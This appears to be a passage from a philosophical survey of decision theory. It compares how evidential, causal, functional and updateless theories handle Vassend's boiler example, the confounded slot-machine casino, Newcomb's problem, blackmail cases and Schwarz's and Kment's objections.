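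CDT does have a practical advantage, because it specifies the quantity to be estimated. Statisticians have worked out when P(Y | do(a)) can be computed from a given causal graph and data, and which formula to use. EDT uses the probability of the outcome given the agent's act and all her evidence, but she must decide which correlations in other people's data apply to her. Any theory of inference that handles the two-stage problem will need a way to represent confounding, and Shpitser is right that the rules of probability alone, applied to the records, do not provide one. But it doesn't follow that EDT recommends withholding the drug, because EDT doesn't require the agent to set her own probabilities equal to the frequencies in the records.

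The four problems therefore test theories of inference more than they test decision rules. The choice of rule would matter if the agent's own act were evidence of a hidden condition, as in the smoking lesion. Suppose a patient knows that a drug is useless and that a dangerous weakness, which she can't detect in herself, causes people to refuse it. If she follows EDT, she takes the drug because refusing it would be evidence that she has the weakness, whereas under CDT she refuses it if it has any side effect.

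## Are there decisions that the emulation cannot capture?

An intervention node gives an evidential agent the same probabilities for interventions as a causal model. Vassend argues that such an agent still can't reproduce some of the reasoning that people base on causal models. His example concerns the option of doing nothing, which discussions of the two theories usually ignore. It involves no predictor and no hidden condition that influences the agent's choice.

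### A system that works if left alone

Someone owns a computer that works well most of the time but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby, and she knows nothing about computers, so she should leave it alone. Vassend thinks she can work this out without estimating any precise probabilities, because two claims are enough:

- Neutrality: leaving the computer alone won't change how likely it is to work.
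- Harm: interfering with it in any way will make it less likely to work.

Vassend's formal version has three variables with two values each. A background condition, U, influences a component, X, and the two together determine the outcome, E, which is success when X matches U and failure otherwise.

For example, let U be the pressure in a boiler and X a valve that should be open when the pressure is high and closed when it is low. Suppose the pressure is high half the time and the valve, which adjusts itself, is in the right position 90% of the time.

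| Pressure | Valve | Result | Boiler left alone | Valve forced open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | open | success | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| high | closed | failure | 0.05 | 0 |
| low | open | failure | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| low | closed | success | 0.45 | 0 |

If the owner leaves the boiler alone, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If she forces the valve open, it succeeds only when the pressure is high, so the probability is 0.5. Forcing the valve closed also gives 0.5. The valve responds to the pressure, but the owner doesn't know it.

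### Why one distribution cannot satisfy both claims

For an evidentialist, the natural way to say that an act makes no difference to an outcome is that learning of the act doesn't change the outcome's probability. Vassend therefore translates neutrality as

P(success | leave alone) = P(success),

and harm as

P(success | force open) < P(success) and P(success | force closed) < P(success).

No probability distribution satisfies all of these if the owner might interfere. She has to perform one of the three acts, so her overall probability of success is an average of the three conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to perform each act. One of the three can't equal that average while the other two are below it, because the average would then be lower than itself.

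Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that she will leave the boiler alone and a 10% chance of each kind of interference. Then

P(success) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.82.

Learning that she will leave it alone raises the probability of success from 0.82 to 0.9, so neutrality is false. She could keep neutrality by setting P(success) to 0.9, but the probabilities of success given the two kinds of interference would then also have to average 0.9, and harm would be false.

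Vassend proves the same result for any number of acts and outcomes, with expected utility in place of the probability of success. He assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which act led to it. He also assumes that the agent's other beliefs are consistent with her having probabilities for her own acts, though she needn't actually have them. For example, a student who gives herself a 20% chance of passing if she studies, 20% if she doesn't, and 90% overall is irrational even if she has no opinion about how likely she is to study, because any weighted average of 20% and 20% is 20%.

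Conditioning on confounders doesn't help either. Within any group of cases that share the same confounders, the overall probability of an outcome is still an average of its probabilities given each act, so the same contradiction arises. This is why Vassend thinks the example is harder for EDT than the smoking lesion, where conditioning on confounders does help.

### Doing nothing in a causal model

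In a causal model, forcing the valve open or closed cuts the arrow from the pressure to the valve. Leaving the boiler alone is not an intervention, so it cuts no arrows and changes no probability tables. The probability of success after doing nothing is therefore the original 0.9 by definition, and either intervention lowers it to 0.5. Doing nothing can be neutral while both interventions are harmful, because the distributions come from different versions of the model and none has to be an average of the others.

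Vassend suggests two reasons why others missed the difference. Many causal theorists treat every decision as an intervention and forget that an agent can also decide not to intervene. And in the usual test cases, all the options change the graph in the same way. Smoking and abstaining, for example, both cut the arrow from the lesion to smoking.

However, the causal theorist can accept neutrality only because 0.9 describes the undisturbed boiler, not her overall degree of belief that the boiler will work. If she too thinks there is a 20% chance that she will interfere, and has to bet on the boiler before deciding whether to, she should use 0.82, like the evidentialist. The question is whether an evidentialist is also entitled to a separate opinion about the undisturbed boiler.

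### Choosing correctly without neutrality

An evidentialist who adds an intervention node for the valve can compare P(success | leave alone) = 0.9 with P(success | force open) = 0.5 and P(success | force closed) = 0.5. She leaves the boiler alone. She never needs her overall probability of success, so she doesn't need neutrality.

Vassend anticipates this reply. He agrees that the enlarged network ranks the options correctly, but says that justifying its probabilities requires two distributions, one for the system alone and one for the system together with the agent. He thinks the difference between them is causal and that an evidentialist has no reason of her own to keep both. If she says the source of her probabilities doesn't matter, he answers that EDT then no longer differs from CDT, the same answer he gives about intervention nodes in general.

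The complaint about two distributions is too strong. The enlarged network is a single distribution, and conditioning it on "leave alone" gives the distribution for the undisturbed boiler. The evidentialist must still believe that the boiler will keep behaving as it has if she leaves it alone. She can base that belief on the boiler's record, provided she has no reason to think that her decision to leave it alone is a sign of anything unusual about the boiler.

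She might instead replace neutrality with the claim that leaving the system alone raises the probability of success. This is consistent with harm and leads to the same choice. Vassend objects that this approach prevents her from forming opinions in the most natural way. If a computer has failed about once every three weeks, it seems reasonable to give it a 2/3 probability of getting through the next week. But an evidentialist's overall probability must also allow for the possibility that she will try to repair it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she tries, and an attempt would lower the computer's chances to 1/3. Her overall probability is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63. Vassend finds it strange that she must have a view about her own future acts before she can assign a probability to anything they might affect, even when she isn't considering a repair.

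This seems less strange given that the record covers weeks in which nobody tried to repair the computer. It therefore supports a probability of 2/3 given that nobody tries next week. A colleague who knows that the owner is tempted to open the case should also be slightly less confident than 2/3. The evidentialist can use the observed frequency as a probability conditional on nobody trying a repair.

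Vassend also answers those who say that EDT only ranks acts and needn't explain how people arrive at the ranking. People often lack the numbers for an expected utility calculation and decide by using claims about neutrality and harm. He thinks a complete theory of rational action should capture these reasons. This is a fair demand, but the evidentialist can reason without numbers too. She can decide to leave the computer alone just by judging that it is more likely to work if she does so than if she does anything else to it.

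Unlike the causal model, her comparison doesn't distinguish between an option that is better because it helps and one that is better because the alternatives do harm. She could draw the distinction by giving the node another value for "nobody is there to interfere". Neutrality would then mean that the system is equally likely to succeed whether she leaves it alone or is absent, which is consistent with her other options doing harm. But she would have to think of adding that value, whereas every causal model already includes the option of changing nothing. Vassend's proof therefore shows that an evidentialist can't define "makes no difference" as "leaves my overall probability unchanged", but it doesn't show that EDT recommends the wrong act.

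### Acts the agent is certain not to perform

The proof's contradiction disappears if the owner is certain that she won't interfere. Both kinds of interference then have zero weight, so her overall probability of success is 0.9 whatever she thinks would happen if she interfered. But on the usual definition, her probabilities conditional on interfering are undefined.

After deliberating, an agent may be certain of what she will do. If probabilities conditional on the act she rejected are then undefined, she can no longer say why it was worse, and she may be unable to correct a mistake. In the "5 and 10" problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it is already certain that it will take the five, EDT leaves the value of taking the ten undefined, so the agent can't conclude that the ten is better. If it arbitrarily assumes that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, it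 takes the five and never finds out that the assumption was wrong.

CDT avoids this gap because computing P(o | do(a)) doesn't involve dividing by the probability of the act. A causal agent therefore always has a value for both bills and takes the ten, as the forum post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* explains. If the agent is a deterministic program that always takes the ten, supposing that it takes the five means supposing that a physical law fails. According to the post, a drawback of CDT is that the agent ignores any other important consequences of that failure, because its causal model assumes that the rest of the world works as usual.

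CDT can give an answer because a causal model's table for an outcome has a row for every value of its parents, including values that never occur. The modeller can't fill in the rows for those values by observing how often the outcome followed the act, and has to know something about how the outcome comes about, for example that a person who picks up a $10 bill has $10.

One of the two main ways evidentialists can fill the gap is to suppose that the agent sometimes makes random errors. Every act then has at least a small probability ε, as in Demski's theorem about self-knowledge, and she can see what happens to her conditional probabilities as ε approaches zero.

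The result depends on where the errors come from. Take the version of the smoking lesion in which half the population has the lesion and smoking is slightly protective, and consider an agent who is almost certain not to smoke. As her chance of smoking by mistake shrinks, her risk of cancer if she abstains approaches 0.40. Her risk if she smokes depends on whether people with the lesion make the mistake more often:

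| Chance of smoking by mistake | P(lesion \| smoke) | P(cancer \| smoke) |
|---|---|---|
| ε with or without the lesion | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| 4ε with the lesion, ε without it | 0.8 | 0.49 |

These figures are the same however small ε is. Smoking looks better than abstaining if the errors are unrelated to the lesion, and worse if people with the lesion make more errors. To get the causal answer, the agent has to assume that her errors are independent of everything else that affects the outcome, the same assumption she had to make about an intervention node.

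The other repair is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Vassend does. The agent can then state P(success | force open) directly, but her other probabilities no longer determine it. If she is certain that she will leave the boiler alone, any value from 0 to 1 is consistent with an overall probability of 0.9, so she needs some other reason to choose 0.5, such as knowledge of how the valve works.

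Treating conditional probabilities as basic also allows the exception in Vassend's proof. An owner who is certain that she will leave the boiler alone can give success a probability of 0.9 overall, 0.9 if she leaves it alone and 0.5 if she interferes. The claims of neutrality and harm are then both true on Vassend's evidential translation. This helps her explain her choice once she has made it, but the two claims remain inconsistent while she still thinks she might interfere.

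### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

In the boiler, the valve's normal behaviour is better than any fixed setting because it carries information about the pressure. The same graph can describe a system whose normal behaviour is harmful. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl constructed such a case in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015) to show that choosing the act with the best do-probability can be a mistake.

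A casino installs two new slot machines, M1 and M2. It has discovered that two facts determine which machine a gambler will choose: whether she is drunk, and whether a machine is blinking. Each is true half the time, independently of the other. Gamblers are naturally drawn to M1 when both are true or both are false, and to M2 when only one is true. They don't know this about themselves. The machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino sets their payout rates accordingly:

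| Gambler | Machine blinking? | M1 pays | M2 pays | Natural choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sober | no | 10% | 50% | M1 |
| sober | yes | 50% | 10% | M2 |
| drunk | no | 40% | 20% | M2 |
| drunk | yes | 20% | 40% | M1 |

In every row, the natural choice is the machine that pays out less often. People who follow their inclination win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15% of the time. The law requires the machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors test them in a randomised trial. In the trial, M1 pays out (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30% of the time, and so does M2. The casino passes, even though its ordinary customers win only half as often as the law requires.

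Neither set of figures helps a gambler decide which machine to play. Both machines paid out 15% of the time among people who chose for themselves, and 30% of the time in the trial. But she can win (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45% of the time by noticing which machine she is about to play and choosing the other one. She doesn't have to know why she is drawn to a machine, or even whether it is blinking.

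The rate of 45% also follows from the other two figures. Half of all gamblers are inclined towards M1. When the inspectors make everyone play M1, these people win 15% of the time, as they would have done anyway. Let q be the rate for the other half, who were inclined towards M2. Then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

so q = 0.45. This calculation combines the records of what people chose with the results of the trial. With more than two machines, it leaves more than one unknown. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose a different experiment, which interrupts people just before they act, records what they were about to do, and then assigns them a machine at random.

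They also simulated learning algorithms that started with no knowledge of the payout rates from the trial and learned by playing 1,000 times. They measured each algorithm's regret, which is how much it loses compared with a player who always picks the better machine for the gambler's condition and the lights. A standard algorithm that ignored the gambler's inclination had an average regret of about 150, as one would expect from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays. When the same algorithm treated the inclination as extra information, its regret fell to about 11. A version that also used the records of ordinary gamblers had a regret of about 1, so most of the improvement came from taking the inclination into account.

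In a second simulated casino, the gamblers have the same habits but the payout rates differ. Here the two simple methods lead to different choices, and both do worse than using the inclination. Gamblers who choose M1 for themselves win 40% of the time, and those who choose M2 win 15%. In a randomised trial, M1 pays out 35% of the time and M2 37.5%. Someone who goes by the frequencies among ordinary gamblers therefore always plays M1, while someone who compares the do-probabilities always plays M2.

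| Strategy | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one's inclination | 15% | 27.5% |
| Always play M1 | 30% | 35% |
| Always play M2 | 30% | 37.5% |
| Toss a coin | 30% | 36.25% |
| Go against one's inclination | 45% | 45% |

### What the casino says about the two theories

Bareinboim and colleagues recommend comparing what each machine would pay out to people with the gambler's inclination. They write this rule as a counterfactual question about how often someone who is about to play M1 would win if she played M2 instead. Such questions belong to the third layer of the causal hierarchy, imagining. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) states the same rule as an ordinary expectation, conditional on both the act and the inclination.

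An evidentialist needs this second way of writing the rule. In a network with separate variables for the gambler's inclination and her act, she conditions on "I am inclined to play M1, and I play M2". If, given her inclination, her act is no further evidence about the drink and the lights, the result is 45%. She is using the idea behind the tickle defence, but here self-knowledge both removes a misleading correlation and lets her work out which machine is better.

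A network that uses one variable for both the inclination and the act can't represent this strategy. If an evidentialist adds an intervention node to such a network, she gets 30% for each machine, as a causal agent does. The node emulates the causal rule correctly, including its failure to distinguish between the machines.

CDT itself does not fail in the casino. It tells an agent to weight hypotheses about the world by her current probabilities, which should reflect everything she has noticed. If she notices that she is drawn to M1, she can rule out the two rows of the first casino's table in which people prefer M2. The other two rows are equally likely, so M1 is worth (10 + 20) / 2 = 15% and M2 is worth (50 + 40) / 2 = 45%. A causal agent therefore plays M2. The example counts against the rule of comparing P(o | do(a)) for the whole population when an agent knows something more specific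 about herself.

If she can't notice her inclination before she acts, neither theory gives her a reason to prefer one machine in the first casino. If she can, she has to treat her first impulse as the evidence. Once she has decided to do the opposite, she may say she is now "inclined" to play M2, but this inclination comes from her reasoning and not from the drink and the lights, so it is no reason to switch back. The strategy also works only if the machines respond just to a gambler's condition. If they could predict her final choice and lower the payout of whichever machine she was going to play, she would be in much the same position as the buyer in the two-box offer, whom a seller exploits by predicting her decision.

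Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that the best strategy that takes the agent's inclination into account is never worse than the best one that ignores it, because an agent who can use the inclination can also ignore it. The two strategies do equally well when nothing influences both the inclination and the outcome. The same applies when one agent takes over a decision from another. A doctor's hunch about a drug may reflect something about the patient that nobody has recorded, so a system that replaces the doctor and ignores her hunch may choose worse treatments than one that asks for it first. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* points out that overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. Researchers may then still be able to learn from whether patients followed their assigned treatment, but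 they can't run the experiment that the casino example requires.

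## Can a causal model be redrawn so that causal decision theory takes one box?

An evidentialist can reach CDT's conclusions by choosing a suitable network. Conversely, some writers keep the causal rule but argue that two-boxers apply it to the wrong causal model, and that on the right one CDT recommends taking only the opaque box. They can argue this because the rule does not specify which graph to draw or which variable in it counts as the agent's choice.

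### Three graphs of Newcomb's problem

Suppose half of all players take one box, and the predictor is correct for 99% of each half. At least three causal graphs fit these figures.

In the standard graph, the agent's character causes both the prediction and the act. In this example, character determines the act, and the predictor reads character correctly 99% of the time. One-boxing and two-boxing characters are equally likely. Intervening on the act doesn't change the prediction, so the opaque box is full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5 whatever the agent does.

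The second graph leaves out character and has an arrow from the act to the prediction. The act now has no parents, so intervening on it cuts no arrows. The opaque box is full with probability 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both.

The third graph has the same arrows as the standard one, but its top variable is the agent's choice, which she sets. This choice might be an earlier intention, or something more abstract, such as the result of a calculation that she and the predictor both carry out. Setting it to "one box" fixes her act and makes it 99% likely that the box is full.

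| Graph | What the agent sets | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character causes prediction and act | the act | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Act causes prediction | the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Choice causes prediction and act | the choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |

All three graphs give the same joint distribution of acts and predictions, so we can't tell from records of past games which is right. An experiment could rule out the second graph. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain that one could estimate the probabilities used in CDT by randomly assigning acts to similar agents, if the predictor can't foresee the assignments. If people assigned to take one box found the million only half the time, the act would not be a cause of the prediction.

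No such experiment could decide between the first graph and the third. If someone randomly assigned people's characters before the predictor examined them, both graphs would imply that 99% of those given a one-boxing character would find the million. The graphs show the same causal relations but differ in which variable the agent controls when she chooses.

### Setting an intention

Wolfgang Spohn defended a version of the third graph in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012), where he argued that causal decision theorists should one-box. An ordinary decision model contains the agent's possible acts and their outcomes, but leaves out the beliefs, desires and intentions that produce the act. Spohn adds these as a further variable, the agent's "decision situation", and calls the enlarged model reflexive. An agent who uses it can compare the effects of different decision situations as well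 as the effects of different acts. Since the predictor responds to how she decides, an intention to take one box has better effects than an intention to take both.

Spohn applies the same idea to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. By the afternoon she has either been paid or not, so drinking seems pointless. But if she knows this at midnight, she can't form the intention. On the reflexive model, it is rational for her to form the intention and then to drink.

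Timing is a difficulty for Spohn's model. The predictor examined the agent yesterday, so it can only have responded to something that existed then. If she had already formed her intention by then, the third graph correctly describes yesterday's decision, and ordinary CDT also implies that she should have formed the intention to one-box. If she is still undecided today, today's intention is another effect of the character she had yesterday. The graph should then have one arrow from character to prediction and another from character to intention, and setting the intention leaves the prediction unchanged. Spohn's model therefore supports one-boxing today only if the state she is now settling is the same one the predictor examined.

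### Setting the output of a computation

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids the problem of timing by adding undated variables to causal networks to represent the outputs of computations. Someone can be uncertain about a program's output before working it out, and two computers running the program will print the same thing. The output can therefore have arrows to events on both machines.

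In timeless decision theory (TDT), the agent represents herself as a computation of this kind. The rule in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", and it extends this control to every other instance or simulation of the same computation. If the predictor made its forecast by simulating her, the output has one arrow to her act and another to the forecast, and intervening on the output changes both. According to Yudkowsky, TDT takes one box, cooperates with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and still follows CDT in Solomon's problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2023) compares the three theories using Bayesian networks and argues that EDT and CDT both fail systematically on parts of such problems.

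The agent still has to decide which events come from the same computation as her act. One proposal, CDT with entanglement, adds a test for this and otherwise leaves CDT unchanged. Two decision procedures are entangled if they would choose the same act whenever they had the same beliefs. The agent finds every variable in her causal graph that is entangled with her decision, and evaluates each option by setting all of them together. She can sometimes tell that two programs are entangled by comparing their text without running either, which avoids an endless loop in which each player simulates the other.

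Entanglement is hard to define correctly. Suppose a trustworthy stranger has tossed a coin. On heads, he would have given the agent $1,000 if he had predicted that she would pay him $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and he asks for the $100. Before the toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. Under the definition above she refuses, because the only entangled decisions in her graph are decisions about paying. A stricter definition requires two procedures to agree in every possible decision problem. It also links her to the version of herself who would have received the $1,000, so she pays. But it stops her cooperating with a player who is identical except for disliking chocolate. Under either definition, the test can find the predictor's calculation only if someone has already put it in the graph.

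### Functional decision theory

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares develop the idea as a general theory (FDT). They describe the agent's decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals and returns an act. The agent asks which output of this function would lead to the best outcome.

They illustrate the connection with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one adds 6288 and 1048 and displays 7336, an observer can be nearly certain that the other will display the same answer for that sum, although neither influences the other. Both "subjunctively depend" on the same function. An agent and an accurate predictor are related in the same way. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor expected her to, and she takes only one.

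FDT was also meant to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion, which has the same causal graph under CDT. The predictor makes its forecast by working out what the agent's function will return, whereas the lesion causes cancer without evaluating any function. The function's output therefore has an arrow to the forecast but none to the lesion, so the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem. The same reasoning applies if the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, because intervening on the output would cut any arrow from the lesion into it.

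As further evidence that the cases differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a causal agent two binding commitments. One takes effect before the prediction and would make her take one box. The other takes effect before the cancer spreads and would make her give up smoking. She would accept the first and reject the second. Her choices show that the cases differ for someone who can commit early, which a causal theorist already accepts. It does not follow that they differ for someone who chooses after the prediction.

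It is debatable how far FDT is still causal. The forum page *timeless decision theory* describes it as a shift from physical to logical causality, in which mathematical facts can influence physical events. The page also reports that Wei Dai, who devised the related updateless decision theory, declined an invitation to be a co-author because he had intended his theory to be closer to EDT.

### Adding the mechanism behind each variable

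MacDermott and colleagues propose "mechanised" causal graphs, in which these theories can be compared directly. Every ordinary variable in such a graph has an extra parent, its mechanism, whose value determines the variable's probability table. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she would do for each possible observation.

In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's decision rule to her act and to the mechanism of the prediction, and from that mechanism to the prediction. The graph doesn't need a separate variable for her character. An agent who follows CDT intervenes on the act, which cuts the arrow from her rule to the act, so the prediction doesn't change. One who follows EDT conditions on the act, which is evidence about her rule and hence about the prediction. One who follows FDT intervenes on the rule, which affects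 the payoff through both the act and the prediction.

The mechanisms make it possible to separate two questions that discussions of FDT often run together. One is whether the agent evaluates single acts in light of what she has observed, or evaluates whole decision rules without first updating on her observations. Theories of the second kind are called updateless. The other question is whether she conditions, intervenes in an ordinary causal model, or intervenes in a "logical-causal" model with arrows for logical dependence. The answers combine to give six theories, which MacDermott and colleagues test on three problems:

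| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

When the boxes are transparent, an agent who chooses a rule without updating on what she sees will choose to leave the thousand if she sees the million, because this rule raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to about $990,000. She follows the rule even after seeing the million.

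Updateless CDT takes one box using ordinary physical causation and no mathematical variables, because the predictor responded to the agent's decision rule. This corresponds to the third graph with a physical variable at the top. But updateless CDT defects against a twin. Although the twins' rules come from the same source code, physically changing the rule in one machine would leave the rule in the other unchanged. For the agent to cooperate, her intervention has to change what the source code produces wherever it runs, which is why FDT needs logical arrows.

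Updateful FDT resembles the second graph. MacDermott and colleagues suggest obtaining its model by reversing the arrow between decision rule and act, so that choosing an act logically affects the rule and, through it, the prediction. They know of no earlier statement of this theory, though they see some similarity to Spohn's. They expect it to differ from EDT on the letter that evidential agents pay $100 million for. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, but the scandal does not depend on the agent's decision function.

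### What could justify the new arrows?

The second graph needs an arrow from today's act to yesterday's prediction. The usual argument for this arrow assumes a perfect predictor, so nobody ever takes both boxes and finds the million. But the standard graph gives this combination a positive probability when someone intervenes on the act, which seems to contradict the description of the problem. On this view, perfect prediction is equivalent to dependence on the act, and the prediction must be downstream of the act for the two to still match under an intervention.

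This argument is wrong because a predictor's perfect record doesn't show that the act controls the prediction. If a barometer had always matched the air pressure, nobody would infer that its needle controls the pressure. Forcing the needle to "low" on a fine day would produce the first mismatch.

The argument succeeds if the predictor would also be right about acts decided at the last moment by a coin toss. That would be experimental evidence for a backward arrow from the act to the prediction, and CDT would recommend one box without any change to the theory. But this differs from the usual Newcomb's problem, which many philosophers, including Kment in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, state with an explicit condition that there is no backward causation. Some one-boxers reply that the fundamental laws of physics hardly distinguish past from future, so arrows need not always follow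 time. However, the boxes, the money and the predictor's notes are large-scale objects, for which the ordinary direction of causation is well established.

The second graph also fails when the boxes are transparent. The agent can see what the predictor did, so the prediction has an arrow to the act. Adding an arrow from act to prediction creates a loop, and a graph with a loop is not a Bayesian network. Accurate prediction may also be impossible, because an agent might resolve to take one box if and only if the million is missing, and any forecast of her act that she could see would then be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making the prediction depend on the decision rule. The predictor forecasts how she would respond to seeing a full box, which it can get right whatever her rule is.

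Arrows from mathematical facts raise a different problem. One can test an arrow between physical events by changing the first event, but nobody can change the sum of 6288 and 1048 to see what the calculators display. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT doesn't explain how an agent could, even in principle, learn the probabilities it needs. People can often guess what would follow if a program had a different output, but there is no formal theory of logical causation to check their guesses against.

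The nearest experiment would be to change the twins' source code before anyone copies it. A causal theorist would agree that this would change both twins' behaviour, but she would deny that a twin who is already running can do the same by deciding. The experiment therefore supports drawing arrows from the source code to the two acts, but not the claim that the agent should choose as though she were setting the code.

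An agent who wants to take one box can avoid logical causation by using updateless EDT, which conditions on the decision rule and so needs only ordinary probabilities. It agrees with FDT on all three problems in the table. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider badly defined. This is uncomfortable for causal theorists, because the version of their theory that would justify cooperating with a twin is harder to apply than updateless EDT.

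### Schwarz's objections to functional decision theory

The fullest criticism of FDT comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections. His *On Functional Decision Theory* begins with a case of blackmail. Someone will be ruined unless she makes a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good, but not perfect, at predicting who will pay. The victim will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, refusing can be the right choice, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz answers that she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

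Whether FDT gives this advice depends on how accurate the blackmailer is, as a commenter named James pointed out. Suppose that ruin costs $100,000 and that everyone who would pay receives a threat. A policy of paying then costs $1. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens 1% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $1,000 on average, so FDT recommends paying. It recommends refusing only if he mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in 100,000. Schwarz accepts that FDT sometimes recommends paying, but his objection requires only one possible case in which it recommends refusing.

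Another reader defended FDT by appealing to perfect prediction. A blackmailer who was never wrong would never threaten anyone who was going to refuse, so the case in which FDT does badly could not arise. If he is occasionally wrong, the case can arise but is rare, and followers of FDT still do better on average. Schwarz replied that he had always meant the imperfect version. He grants that selfish followers of FDT often end up better off across a population, but he judges a decision theory by how well it does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. By that standard, an agent who has already been blackmailed does better by paying, and one who sees both transparent boxes does better by taking both. Neither he nor his critics could find a neutral reason to choose between judging a theory by each decision problem and judging it by average results across a population.

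This is the same disagreement as the one over whether two-boxers' poverty counts against them, except that in the blackmail case and with transparent boxes, the agent can see that the act FDT recommends will leave her worse off than the alternative. The one-boxer in the original Newcomb's problem doesn't know what she is giving up. A theorist who justifies one-boxing by evaluating decision rules rather than individual acts has to accept FDT's recommendations in these cases too, unless the theorist also lets the agent update on what she sees.

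In Schwarz's next case, an agent's choice is logically linked to a decision made before he was born. A man wonders whether to have a child. He is sure that it would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have the child. Suppose that a good life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 80 and non-existence 0, and that p is the probability that his father's decision matched his. Under FDT, if he has the child, he exists only if his father's decision matched his, and if he doesn't, he exists only if it differed. Having the child is therefore worth 80p and not having it is worth 100(1 − p), so FDT recommends having the child whenever p is above about 0.56. CDT recommends not having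 the child, because he already exists whatever he chooses and his life would be better without one.

Defenders replied that the story is incoherent, because his father could have had the same reason only if his grandfather had also faced the choice, and so on without end. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some evidence that his father faced the same choice, and that this evidence can be misleading. Another reader objected that the comparison is unfair because followers of the two theories face different prospects. They do, but the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers usually face a full box and two-boxers an empty one.

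His more technical objections concern the intervention on a mathematical function. If the function returns "both boxes", supposing that it returns "one box" means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so the supposition would imply both that the box is full and that it is empty. If the agent instead keeps her basic mathematical beliefs and blocks these inferences, her revised beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. She also needs to know what else to change. Supposing a different output for one problem might or might not change the function's output for similar problems, and FDT's recommendation can depend on whether it does. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general account of such suppositions.

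They respond that CDT also requires impossible suppositions, since the agent must consider what would happen if her act changed while her decision function stayed the same. Schwarz denies this. When a causal theorist supposes that she takes one box, she can also suppose that her decision function returned "one box". She holds only the contents of the box fixed, so at most she has to suppose that the predictor made a mistake, which is possible.

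Schwarz suggests that FDT could avoid supposing mathematical falsehoods by asking what would be the case if the agent were the kind of person who takes one box. This supposition is contingent, since such people exist. The change would bring FDT close to earlier proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier about choosing dispositions, and to the third graph with a physical variable at the top. The objections about blackmail and transparent boxes would remain, because the agent would still be evaluating something other than the act in front of her.

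He also thinks that giving agents different preferences is an easier way to get some of the behaviour that FDT's defenders want. An agent who cares as much about her twin's prison sentence as her own will cooperate under CDT, and one who would rather be ruined than give in won't pay a blackmailer. Evolution may have given people such preferences for this reason. These preferences can make cooperation rational without any change to the causal graph, but they don't lead to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where nobody else's welfare is at stake. Schwarz accepts this because he thinks the agent should take both boxes.

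### Kment's mixed rule

Boris Kment agrees that CDT needs to change, but he does not redraw the arrows in the causal model. He starts from an example of Ahmed's in which the past acts as a perfect predictor. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does. She can raise her arm or not, and either act is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the world and the laws made it inevitable that she would not raise it.

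| | Not raising it was inevitable | Not raising it was not inevitable |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise arm | $1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, then not raising it can't have been inevitable, so she loses $1. If she doesn't raise it, then not raising it was inevitable, and she wins $1. She knows all this in advance. But she can't influence the past or the laws, and raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, so under CDT she should raise it and accept a certain loss. Kment and Ahmed both think she should keep her arm down.

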